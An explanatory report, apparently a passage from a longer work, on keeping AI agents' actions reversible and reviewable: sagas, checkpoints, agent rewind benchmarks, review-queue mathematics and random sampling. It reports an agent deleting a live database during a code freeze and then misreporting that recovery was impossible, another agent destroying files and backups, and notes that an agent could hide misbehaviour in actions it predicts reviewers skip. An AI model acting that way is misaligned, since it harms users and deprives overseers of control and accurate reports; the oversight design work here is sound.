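Stock markets have long held trades in a similar way. Two parties agree on a price and quantity at once, but the shares and money change hands later, when the trade settles. In the United States, settlement used to take five business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, adopted a three-day standard in 1993, a two-day standard in 2017, and then a one-day standard (SEC, 2023). The one-day standard took effect on 28 May 2024.

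A shorter gap leaves less time for one side to go bankrupt before it pays. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes most of these trades, keeps a fund of its members' money to cover losses when this happens. DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) puts the fund's average size at $9.8 billion after the change, down from $12.8 billion in the three months before it.

But firms also use the gap to find and correct errors. The broker sends a record of the trade, and the investor or an agent affirms that the details are right. DTCC's *The Key to T+1 Success* (2024) warned that the time for dealing with problems would shrink from a full day to about five hours. The deadline for affirming a trade would move from 11:30 the next morning to 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. In December 2023, firms affirmed only 69% of trades that early. The SEC recognized that more trades might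 fail to settle on time as a result, and one of its commissioners, Mark Uyeda, warned that there would be less time to address errors and fraud, according to Cooley PubCo (2023).

DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) shows that firms affirmed 94.8% of trades by the evening deadline in April 2026, up from 88.4% in May 2024. The share of trades that failed to settle on time rose only from 2.00% to 2.14% where DTCC nets trades against each other, and from 2.83% to 3.01% where it settles them individually. These figures don't measure how many wrong trades settled on time because nobody noticed them.

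Firms coped by checking earlier and automating more of the work. In April 2026, they met the deadline for 97% of trades with automatic affirmation, but only 80% of those that a custodian (a bank that holds an investor's shares) had to affirm. Affirming a trade is easier to automate than reviewing an agent's emails, since a program only has to compare two records of the same trade. The shop could shorten the hold on any price that a program can compare with the supplier's file, and keep a longer hold on emails.

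Time zones also matter. Swift, a network that carries messages between banks, found that a year after the change, late settlement of trades in North America had risen 9% for firms in Asia and the Pacific and 5% for firms in Europe, but had fallen 7% for firms in North America. A five-hour window that suits an office in New York falls in the middle of the night in much of Europe. An owner whose agent works around the clock has the same problem if all the reviewers live in one time zone.

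An agent's owner can cancel a held action more freely than a trader can cancel an unsettled trade. The owner can drop an unsent email for any reason, while a trader can correct a wrong account number before settlement but cannot back out because the price was a mistake. However, competing brokers all have the same standard period between trade and settlement, so none of them falls behind by using all of it. An agent's owner usually has to choose a delay alone, and may fall behind competitors that don't wait as long.

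## Undoing effects that have already gone out

Some harmful effects will get past every check. People can then change the outcome only by restoring a recorded earlier state or by compensating with a new action, such as a refund.

Restoring an earlier state often destroys other people's work. Suppose an airline has sold 80 seats on a flight when a program books one more, then has to cancel it an hour later. Resetting the database to 80 would erase every booking made during that hour from the count, so the program should compensate by subtracting one from the current figure. Exact restoration is also impossible once an outsider has acted on the change, so most effects that reach customers need compensation.

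### Sagas

The airline example comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, who wanted to stop long database jobs from holding up short ones. A database normally locks the records a job uses until the whole job is finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem split the job into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, that each commit immediately and release their records. Every step except the last has a counter-step, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

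T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A saga is a job in which either every step succeeds or the system runs the counter-steps for the completed steps in reverse order. This method suits agents that work without pausing, because nobody has to wait for the whole job to finish. But other people can see half-finished work and act on it. Atomix has the same drawback, because it runs reversible effects immediately and compensates for them later.

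The last step needs no counter-step because the job is complete once it succeeds. An owner should therefore put the action hardest to undo, such as the email telling a customer that everything is arranged, at the end.

The system records each counter-step and its details, such as a booking number, when the original step finishes. It also needs a safe copy of the counter-step's code, since a crash could destroy the running program. For an agent, this also lets people write and test the counter-steps beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to improvise them after a mistake.

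Garcia-Molina and Salem admit that counter-steps can be hard to design. A second letter can explain the first, and a stop-payment order can cancel a cheque, but they know of no counter-step for firing a missile.

### When a counter-step fails

Suppose a builder orders 40 drills from the tool shop for delivery on Friday. The shop's agent handles the order in three steps.

| Step | Action | Counter-step |
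|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 40 drills from the supplier at €60 each | Cancel the order: free until 17:00, then a 10% fee |
| 2 | Charge the builder €3,600 | Refund €3,600 |
| 3 | Book a lorry for Friday | None, as this is the last step |

At 16:30 the agent finds that no lorry is available on Friday, so step 3 fails and the sale can't go ahead. The system first tries to refund the builder, but the payment company rejects the refund because the builder has closed that card account. Trying again would produce the same error.

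Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that the programmer supply an alternative counter-step or that a person fix the problem by hand. The shop's alternative is a bank transfer, but an employee has to phone for the builder's account number. The saga holds no locks in the meantime, so the shop's other work can continue.

If the system follows strict reverse order, it will wait for the refund before cancelling the drills, and the supplier will charge the shop €240 if the builder doesn't call back until 18:00. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that undo steps don't always have to run in exact reverse order and can sometimes run in parallel. The refund and the cancellation don't depend on each other, so the system should cancel the drills at once.

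The shop still owes the builder €3,600, and the saga is in neither of the two states that the system guarantees. A named person has to be responsible for that debt, or it may stay in a log of failed steps until the builder complains.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

The shop knew that its refund had failed, but an agent can't always tell whether a request succeeded. If a service makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error, tries again and pays twice.

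*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) tested how agents cope with such faults in 36 workflows across eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging. Each trial runs the agent twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. This distinguishes agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task even without a fault. A program checks both the final state and a log of every effect, since an agent can reach the correct final state after charging a customer twice.

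The main study tested two small open models on 12 of the workflows, and the fault was always a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When a fault was added to cases they had completed normally, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. With simple retry, in which the agent repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of trials left a duplicated effect.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Attaching keys raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gain was small because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that honoured the keys, though on those three the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. For a subscription renewal, recovery rose from 40% to 100%. On five workflows without keys or any similar protection,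 simple retry duplicated the effect in all 400 trials.

More capable models did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of normal runs but recovered only 21% of the time with simple retry. When Sah and colleagues changed all 12 workflows so that the services honoured keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. An owner should find out whether a service honours keys before letting an agent make payments through it. If it doesn't, the agent should check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. Checking first raised recovery from 43% to 75% in a later test on four workflows.

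Faults in the middle of a change were much harder to recover from. On the same four workflows, simple retry and keys never worked, and checking first worked in only 26% of cases. In one workflow, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked all further attempts, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

UndoBench provides little evidence about how well effects can be undone. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because their agents had no counter-steps prepared, and checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service. An owner who prepares counter-steps might do much better.

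There is little other evidence. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates rather than a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss a large literature.

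### How often to save a checkpoint

To restore a state, a system needs a checkpoint, a saved copy it can return to. Frequent checkpoints take time, but with infrequent ones a failure destroys more work. Operators of supercomputers have faced this trade-off for decades. If C is the time needed to save a checkpoint, M is the mean time between failures and W is the interval between checkpoints, then

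share of time lost ≈ C / W + W / (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average happen halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the approximation that Young published in 1974:

W = √(2 × C × M)

If a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and the system fails every four hours, W is 537 seconds, or about nine minutes, and the system loses 3.7% of its time. It would lose almost 13% if it saved once an hour and about 17% if it saved every minute.

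El-Sayed and Schroeder's *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice* tested the formula on failure logs from 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Failures there did not follow the regular random pattern that Young had assumed, but the formula's interval usually wasted within 2% of the time that the best possible fixed interval would have. Misjudging M by a factor of two increased the waste by only 5 to 10%.

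Agents break a more important assumption, that somebody notices each failure immediately. Unlike a crashed computer, an agent that has wrongly priced a drill at €9 keeps running, and the next checkpoint saves that price along with everything else.

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a different formula for errors that only a test can reveal. The system runs a test taking time V just before each checkpoint, and saves only if the test passes. An error then costs the whole interval instead of half of it, so

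W = √(M × (C + V))

If the test takes 50 seconds, the best interval in the example rises to about 15 minutes, and the share of time lost rises from 3.7% to about 13%. Even these figures assume that the test catches every error, and a test that only checks whether the price list opens would miss the €9 drill.

An owner without a reliable test has to keep checkpoints for longer than it takes to notice an error. If the shop saves a checkpoint every nine minutes and keeps only the last ten, the oldest is about an hour and a half old. If an employee notices a wrong price after two hours, every checkpoint contains it. Covering an eight-hour delay takes about 55 checkpoints, which is practical if the system stores only the differences between them.

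Two other assumptions fail. A supercomputer that repeats a calculation should get the same result, but an agent may do something different the second time, or misread the same supplier's file again. The formula also counts only lost computing time, but restoring an agent to its 9:00 state doesn't undo the emails it sent to customers at 9:05.

For an agent that works on files, a checkpoint may take so little time that the formula is unnecessary. BranchFS can create a branch in a fraction of a millisecond, so a system can save before every change.

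### Rewinding the agent along with its files

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, meaning the conversation and tool results the model is working from. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

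The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks. Whenever an agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had failed, and a run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

| What the agent did after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carried on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Started again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% |
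| Could rewind files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Could rewind files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Could rewind files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Could rewind context only, with a note | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the agent's context was worse than never rewinding. The agent went back to an earlier point in its reasoning, but its abandoned changes were still in the files.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 stuck runs and continued each one from the same point, both with and without rewinding. With rewinding, 30% recovered, compared with 8% without it. On an existing set of command-line tasks, where agents already did well, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

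One of the engineering tasks included six deliberately broken image files that the agent had to leave unchanged. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. When it carried on from there, it made new broken files, but their contents differed from the originals, so it failed. With rewinding, it returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its earlier repairs and passed.

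In another arrangement, a small model reviewed every action beforehand and blocked any it classified as unsafe. With this review, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks. This suggests that when a system can restore everything, letting an agent make mistakes and undo them may allow it to complete much more work than trying to prevent them all. But the experiment measured completed tasks, not harm, and a better reviewer would presumably block fewer useful actions.

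AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so network requests and changes in outside services remain. It also depends on the agent getting feedback that its work is wrong. In the engineering tasks, the agent got this feedback after each submission, but the tool shop's agent would get none about its €9 drill. And the agent decides when to rewind, but oversight requires that an employee be able to order a rewind.

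### How an undo can do damage

Restoring a whole database also deletes everyone's later work. It is safer, though slower, to load the old version as a separate copy, compare it with the live one, and put back only what the agent changed.

An undo can also cause a second payment. If the agent pays an invoice at 9:30 and the shop then restores it to its 9:25 state, its context no longer shows the payment, so it may pay again. AgentRewind reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of repeating them, but the agent can still repeat an outside action it took after the checkpoint.

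Idempotency keys help only if the second request produces the same key. UndoBench's keys depend on the task, the tool and the details of the call, so if the agent words the payment reference differently, the service treats it as a new payment. The service would also treat two genuine payments with identical details as one. The owner should therefore keep a list of outside effects where no restore can change it, and give the list to the agent after every rewind.

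Backups don't help if the agent can delete them, as happened at PocketOS, which lost its backups along with its database. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends read-only backups and recovery systems that work independently of the agent.

He also doubts that an agent should repair its own damage. In a case he describes, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked, so it moved the files one at a time into a folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse this, it was still relying on the same false assumption, so it searched for files that no longer existed and couldn't repair the damage.

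People make mistakes in a hurry too. In 2012, Knight Capital's engineers tried to reverse a faulty software release and made the firm's losses worse. Rollback can also give attackers a new way into the system, so an owner should restrict who can start it and log each use.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. During that time, the agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change.

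When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent said it had destroyed all the earlier versions and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases, according to his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reprinted. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

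A wrong answer like this can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. Someone who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding the database, overwrite what was left, or let the undo window pass. The agent had no special information about whether recovery was possible, so the answer should come from the service that holds the backups, through a page or command the agent doesn't control.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent building an application could not reach the application's live data. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. According to NDTV, Masad pointed out that Replit already had backups that a user could restore with one click, and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune,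 Replit's changes also included improvements to rollback.

Separating the databases probably matters most, because it removes the need for an undo. Replit's rollback also removes more than some users would want. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from the company's documentation, which says that rolling back also removes the user's own later edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. Removing the conversation fits AgentRewind's finding that files and context should go back together. But because the rollback also removes the user's edits, the longer a user keeps working before rolling back, the more of their own work they lose.

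### Cancelling trades

US stock exchanges can cancel a completed trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far from the market's. A firm that wants a trade cancelled generally has to ask within 30 minutes of the trade, no matter when it notices the problem.

The exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the mistake. During the main trading session, it can cancel a trade only if the two prices differ by at least 10% for shares costing up to $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% for those above $50. Outside the main session, these thresholds double. For a $40 share, a sale at $39 would stand, but the exchange could cancel one at $30. Since 2022, exchanges have reviewed few trades from the main session, because automatic price bands now prevent most trades at prices this far off.

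If the price is within the threshold, whoever made the mistake bears the loss. If the exchange cancels the trade, someone who did nothing wrong can bear it instead. Suppose one firm sells 1,000 shares at $30 by mistake, and the buyer resells them at $39. The exchange cancels the first sale but not the resale, so the buyer now owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have. Buying them at $40 turns its apparent $9,000 profit into a $1,000 loss.

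On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange opened trading in many stocks without its usual opening auctions, which collect orders and set a fair first price. Without them, some large companies' shares jumped or fell sharply within minutes, and the exchange later cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks. It traced the problem to a manual error in configuring its disaster recovery system. Member firms could claim compensation from the exchange for some of their losses, up to a limit.

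An exchange can cancel trades because both sides accepted its rules before trading and because it can correct both sides' records. The tool shop can't do the same to a customer who bought a €9 drill and sold it to a neighbour. But it can also set a rule in advance by stating in its terms, where the law allows, that a sale becomes final only when it confirms the order. If it confirms orders an hour after customers place them, it can cancel during that hour without having to supply the drills.

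## Running a review queue that people can keep up with

The tool shop can cancel an order for a €9 drill only if somebody notices the price before the hour is up. A review queue doesn't reduce the agent's output, even when the reviewers have fallen far behind, so an overloaded queue can go unnoticed for a long time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

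### How a queue fills up

Suppose actions reach the queue at random times, λ per hour on average, and one reviewer can check μ per hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ,

average stay = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a reviewer can clear 60 actions an hour and 50 arrive, an action takes an average of 6 minutes to go from arrival to verdict. If 58 arrive, the average is 30 minutes. At 60 or more, the backlog grows without end. Actions have to wait even when the reviewer is faster than the agent, because they arrive in clusters and the reviewer can't use idle time to review actions that haven't arrived yet.

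Little's law gives the number of items in the queue, including the one the reviewer is checking:

average number of items = λ × average stay

By Little's law, the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average time an item spends there. With 50 arrivals an hour and an average time of 6 minutes, the queue holds 5 items on average. With 58 arrivals and 30 minutes, it holds 29. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, provided the queue isn't growing, so the queue's owner can also use it to calculate the average time from the number of items. If the queue usually holds 29 items and 58 arrive each hour, the average item spends half an hour there.

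You can't tell from the average how long the slowest items wait. In the €9 drill example, customers start ordering after about 20 minutes. If the reviewer takes items in the order they arrive, the share that stay longer than t is e^(−(μ − λ) × t), which gives the last column of this table.

| Arrivals per hour | Average stay | Items in the queue | Reviewed after more than 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
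| 40 | 3 minutes | 2 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 | 4% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 11 | 19% |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 29 | 51% |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

A review that arrives after the undo window has closed can't change what happened, though it may help someone correct the agent's instructions. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of harmful actions at either arrival rate, the queue prevents about 77% of the harm at 50 arrivals an hour but only 39% at 58, because more reviews come too late.

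The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly one minute, the average stay at 58 arrivals an hour would be about 15 minutes instead of 30. But agents often produce work in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

A reviewer who works faster than an agent can still fall behind if the agent runs around the clock. An agent that produces 50 items an hour produces 1,200 a day, while a reviewer who clears 60 an hour clears 480 in an eight-hour day.

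Near the limit, small changes have large effects. Keeping eight of the 58 items out of the queue cuts the average stay from 30 minutes to 6. Adding a second reviewer who works from the same list cuts it to a little over one minute.

### What belongs in the queue

Most actions that change nothing can stay out of the review queue, but not all, since the PocketOS deletion began when an agent read an access token. Irreversible actions belong in the queue only while the system is still holding them back. The queue then contains held actions and live changes that somebody can still reverse or offset.

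Programs can check many of these. The shop doesn't need a person to confirm that a new price equals the supplier's price plus the usual margin. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for any property that doesn't require judgement, so that people can focus on the rest.

Grouping reduces the number of items further. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. Several tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues asked for something similar because they kept writing the same feedback on one conversation after another. The shop could treat 40 new paint prices from one supplier's notice as a single item. A list of 5,000 prices from 30 suppliers would be too large, since a reviewer would have to approve most of it unread.

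An owner can estimate beforehand whether people would have time to read what the agents write. Hochstein discusses figures from Anthropic's staff study in which reading a week of the agents' output would take 26 hours in legal and policy work and 43 hours in finance and accounting. That is 65% of a 40-hour week in the first case and more than the whole week in the second, not counting the time needed to judge the agents' actions.

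### Which item comes first

Suppose four changes are waiting at 10:00 and each takes five minutes to check. The value of checking a change promptly is the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the loss that the check could still prevent.

| Change | Value of a timely review | Undo window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 2,000 drills | €240 | 17:00, when free cancellation ends |
| 90% price cut, already live | €160 | 10:10, when customers will probably start ordering |
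| Offer email on hold | €50 | 10:05, when the system will send it |
| Newsletter on hold | €20 | 10:10, when the system will send it |

If the reviewer starts with the most valuable item, the drill order and the price cut take until 10:10. By then both messages have gone out and the shop has lost reviews worth €70, even though the order could have waited until the afternoon.

Planning the reviews by closing time works better. The system adds items to the plan one by one, earliest closing time first. Whenever a review would finish too late, the system drops the least valuable item from the plan so far. Here the reviewer checks the email, then the price cut, then the drill order, and misses only the newsletter, worth €20. If all reviews take equally long, no other order loses less value. The system could also extend the newsletter's hold so that the reviewer can check it too.

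Putting urgent items first delays the others only slightly. Suppose 58 items arrive each hour, six of them urgent, and the reviewer always takes an urgent item next if one is waiting. The average time from arrival to the end of review falls from 30 minutes to about 2 for urgent items and rises only to 33 for the rest.

The agent shouldn't set the priority of its own requests. Hochstein argues that agents are bad at competing for people's attention because they have no good model of what the person is doing or trying to achieve. One response at Anthropic has been an agent that sorts other agents' requests. For the shop, a simple program would probably do better, since it can calculate the priority from the type of action, the amount of money and the time left to undo the action.

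### What the reviewer should see

For the drill, the reviewer needs the old and new prices, the line in the supplier's file, any orders since the change, and the time left before the window closes. All of this fits on one screen. Six hours of a coding agent's work is much harder to review, because the decision that matters may be one line among thousands.

People cope with the review load by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

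In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 cases in which the second shortcut fails. Each case is a small change to a software project that alters behaviour described in the project's documents. One change, for example, made a program accept answers similar to the correct one when it should have required an exact match. The projects' existing tests passed before and after each change, so a reviewer who relied on them would have missed all 500.

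The same study used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut off each session before the objection and asked AI models to find the decision that needed checking, along with the evidence for it. On average, three models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% of the time on the longest third.

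Sun and colleagues then used a program with no AI in it to reorganize the record before the models read it. The program grouped the messages and tool calls into activities, each containing the user's request, the agent's actions and its response, with links to the original text. This raised the result on the longest sessions by 11 percentage points. All eight models tested did better across the full 100 sessions, but the best reached only 61%.

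With the new arrangement, one of the models chose better evidence but described the decision slightly less well. The study didn't test human reviewers, who might gain more from the grouping because they read more slowly, or less because they already skip most of the record.

A reviewer should treat the agent's own summary as a claim to check against the log. Review after the fact catches less when an agent conceals what it did. An honest summary can also mislead, since people tend to agree with a recommendation they read before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision first. At the shop, an employee could enter a price for the drill before seeing the agent's. This takes too long to do for every item but would suit a few expensive ones.

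### What a verdict sets off

A reviewer's verdict has to trigger an action, or it only creates a record. The shop could connect its buttons to actions like these.

| Verdict | If the effect is on hold | If the effect is live |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Repeat the automated checks, then release it | Close the item |
| Correct | Release the corrected version | Put the correction in place and compensate anyone affected |
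| Reject | Drop it, along with any work that depends on it | Reverse or offset it, then look for similar actions |
| Can't tell | Extend the hold and ask a named colleague | Ask a named colleague, and reverse it if nobody answers in time |

Without the last option, an unsure reviewer has to guess, and approving is usually less work. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues had only two choices for each conversation. One tutor wanted more fine-grained choices, and another got around the limit by referring difficult cases to the teaching assistants.

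The study also shows how reviewers react when their verdicts rarely change anything. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week, but the lecturer first wanted to find out how good their feedback was. The researchers used it to change the AI assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week. In the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their work had any effect. In the second, after the change, all eight still raised the problem. One tutor said that giving feedback on a mistake had felt like "a dopamine hit", but others found the work tedious. As the term went on, the tutors mentioned reviewing less and less in their weekly meetings.

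Seven tutors valued a software filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and several liked being able to share interesting ones with each other. But Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between the reviewer's verdict and the system's behaviour. The evidence comes from eight students on one course, and the study doesn't report how many bad answers they caught. Still, the cause is plausible, and the shop can easily address it by telling the reviewer what each rejection saved and how it changed the agent's instructions.

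The tutors were also inconsistent about what counted as a mistake. One judged the same thing to be a problem in one chat but not in another. A short written standard with worked examples would make verdicts more consistent and faster.

### Checking a sample

If the queue is still too long, the reviewer can check a random sample. Let f be the share of actions reviewed, d the reviewer's detection rate, and k the number of harmful actions. Then

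chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k

Each harmful action has a probability f × d of being sampled and recognized, so it goes undetected with probability 1 − f × d. The probability that all k go undetected is (1 − f × d)^k.

If reviewers check a 10% sample of an agent's actions and recognize 80% of the harmful ones they check, they have an 8% chance of catching any single harmful action. Their chance of catching at least one rises to 57% if there are ten harmful actions and 98% if there are fifty. On average, 11 or 12 harmful actions go through before the first catch. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but it is unlikely to stop a rare disaster.

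The result depends as much on the reviewer as on the size of the sample. At the 13.6% detection rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the chance of catching at least one of ten mistakes falls from 57% to 13%. The formula also assumes that each detection is independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a supplier quotes prices without tax will miss the resulting mistake every time.

Finding a mistake is much more useful if the reviewer then searches for the same mistake elsewhere. Suppose the shop finds one wrong price in a sample of Monday's changes, and a search turns up nine more. If it can still reverse those nine, the sample has done nearly as much good as a full review. Sampling therefore suits changes that can be undone for a long time, while changes that can be undone only briefly need a full review or a hold. The sample also has to be unpredictable because, as Mitchell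 and colleagues point out, an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could limit its problematic behaviour to those actions.

A reviewer can catch more harmful actions by reading some actions carefully than by skimming them all. Suppose 50 actions arrive each hour. A reviewer who skims them all in under a minute each might catch 20% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who takes three minutes per action can clear 20 an hour, and can handle 16 an hour with an average of 15 minutes from arrival to the end of review. If this reviewer detects 80% of the harmful actions they read, they catch 26% of all harmful actions even when they pick what to read at random. If the riskiest third of the actions contains 60% of the harmful ones, reading that third catches 48%.

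### What the work does to reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee a machine gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examined earlier kinds of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators practise less and lose track of what is going on. They are then least prepared in the rare emergencies they were kept on to handle.

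The same could happen at the shop. An employee who set prices by hand for years would see at once that €9 is an absurd price for a drill, but someone who has only ever approved the agent's prices might miss it. After a few years, the shop may have nobody left who knows the market well enough to check the agent's prices.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from people's own accounts of their work, or from other tasks such as writing essays with an AI model. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that search engine users judge the results themselves, while an agent's overseer has to follow a plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect more difficulty with agents, but it doesn't show how quickly skills fade or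 how much practice would preserve them.

An overloaded review queue can also produce poor training data, because developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would then make careless approval more likely.

Most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list concern how the work is organized. Reviewers should take breaks, work in shifts, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. The owner shouldn't pay them by the number of items they clear, or choose reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved. At the shop, a sales manager with a monthly target should not approve discounts.

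The owner can also watch for signs that a reviewer is losing attention. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated items take no longer than simple ones, the reviewer has probably stopped reading. Planting errors in the queue tests this more directly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know the owner is timing them may also leave items open longer.

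All this affects μ in the queue formula. A reviewer may be able to clear sixty items an hour, but Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands from about the fiftieth item on, which a reviewer at that pace reaches within the first hour. The shop should set μ at the fastest pace at which the reviewer still catches most errors. If careful review takes two minutes per item and a reviewer can do it well for four hours a day, that person can clear at most 120 items a day. Planning for 80% of that, or 96 items, keeps an item's average stay in the queue, including review, near 10 minutes.

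### What change boards achieved

Large companies have long had people approve risky changes to their software, often through a change advisory board whose members don't work on the software themselves. DORA, a research programme at Google, reported in *Accelerate* (2019) that survey respondents whose organizations required approval from such a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that this approval reduced the share of changes that failed. It also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

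A survey can't establish that approvals cause poor performance. Organizations often add approvals after something has gone wrong, as DORA says, so the poor performance may come first. Slow delivery also counts as low performance, and an approval step is bound to slow delivery somewhat. The finding on failures is therefore more informative than the figure of 2.6.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses records of more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which go through a shortened process, caused new incidents.

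This doesn't prove that the boards were useless, because major changes are more complex and staff may prepare more carefully when they have to face a board. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year also had fewer incidents. But a board that never rejects a change isn't stopping bad changes when it reviews them. The FCA, like DORA, found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases did better.

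Neither study compared review with no review. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague on the same team, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for risky changes. It criticizes the use of approvers who are too far from the work to understand it, and processes that treat every change the same way.

Much of this should carry over to agents. A manager who approves a hundred actions from systems they have never used is like a change board, and an agent held up by a slow reviewer will also accumulate a large batch. Two differences favour more human review of agents. A person who writes code understands it and can answer a reviewer's questions, but there may be nobody who fully understands what an agent has written. Software teams can also use tests and rollback to catch or undo mistakes that reviewers miss, while a shop whose agent emails customers has neither.

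Code written with AI already puts this kind of review under strain. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* analysed 1,110 comments from Google engineers, collected in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers could produce large changes quickly, but reviewers still had to check every line, so part of the time saved in writing became extra work for reviewers. *Balancing AI tensions* also cites DORA's 2025 survey, in which greater use of AI was associated with both faster delivery and less stable software. Google Cloud (2025) explains that a larger volume of changes causes instability when a team lacks strong tests and fast feedback. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the extra checking a "verification tax" and tells organizations to expect that testing and change approval will have to grow with the volume of code.

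Data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring review times, suggests how large the effect could be. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that the median time a code change spends in review has risen 441%, compared with a 91% rise in its data a year earlier. Many causes could contribute, but the queue formula shows that a small increase in arrivals can be enough to produce a jump of about this size. If a reviewer clears 60 items an hour, a 16% increase in arrivals, from 50 an hour to 58, makes the average stay five times as long.

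Baolin and Harvey advise teams to keep changes small and to give authors AI-generated feedback while the code is still in progress. For an agent, this means running the automated checks first and letting the agent fix the problems they find, so that only unresolved questions enter the review queue.

### Letting AI models review

An agent that produces 1,200 items a day would need 12 or 13 careful human reviewers, each checking 96 items a day. An AI reviewer can read all 1,200 and send the doubtful ones to people.

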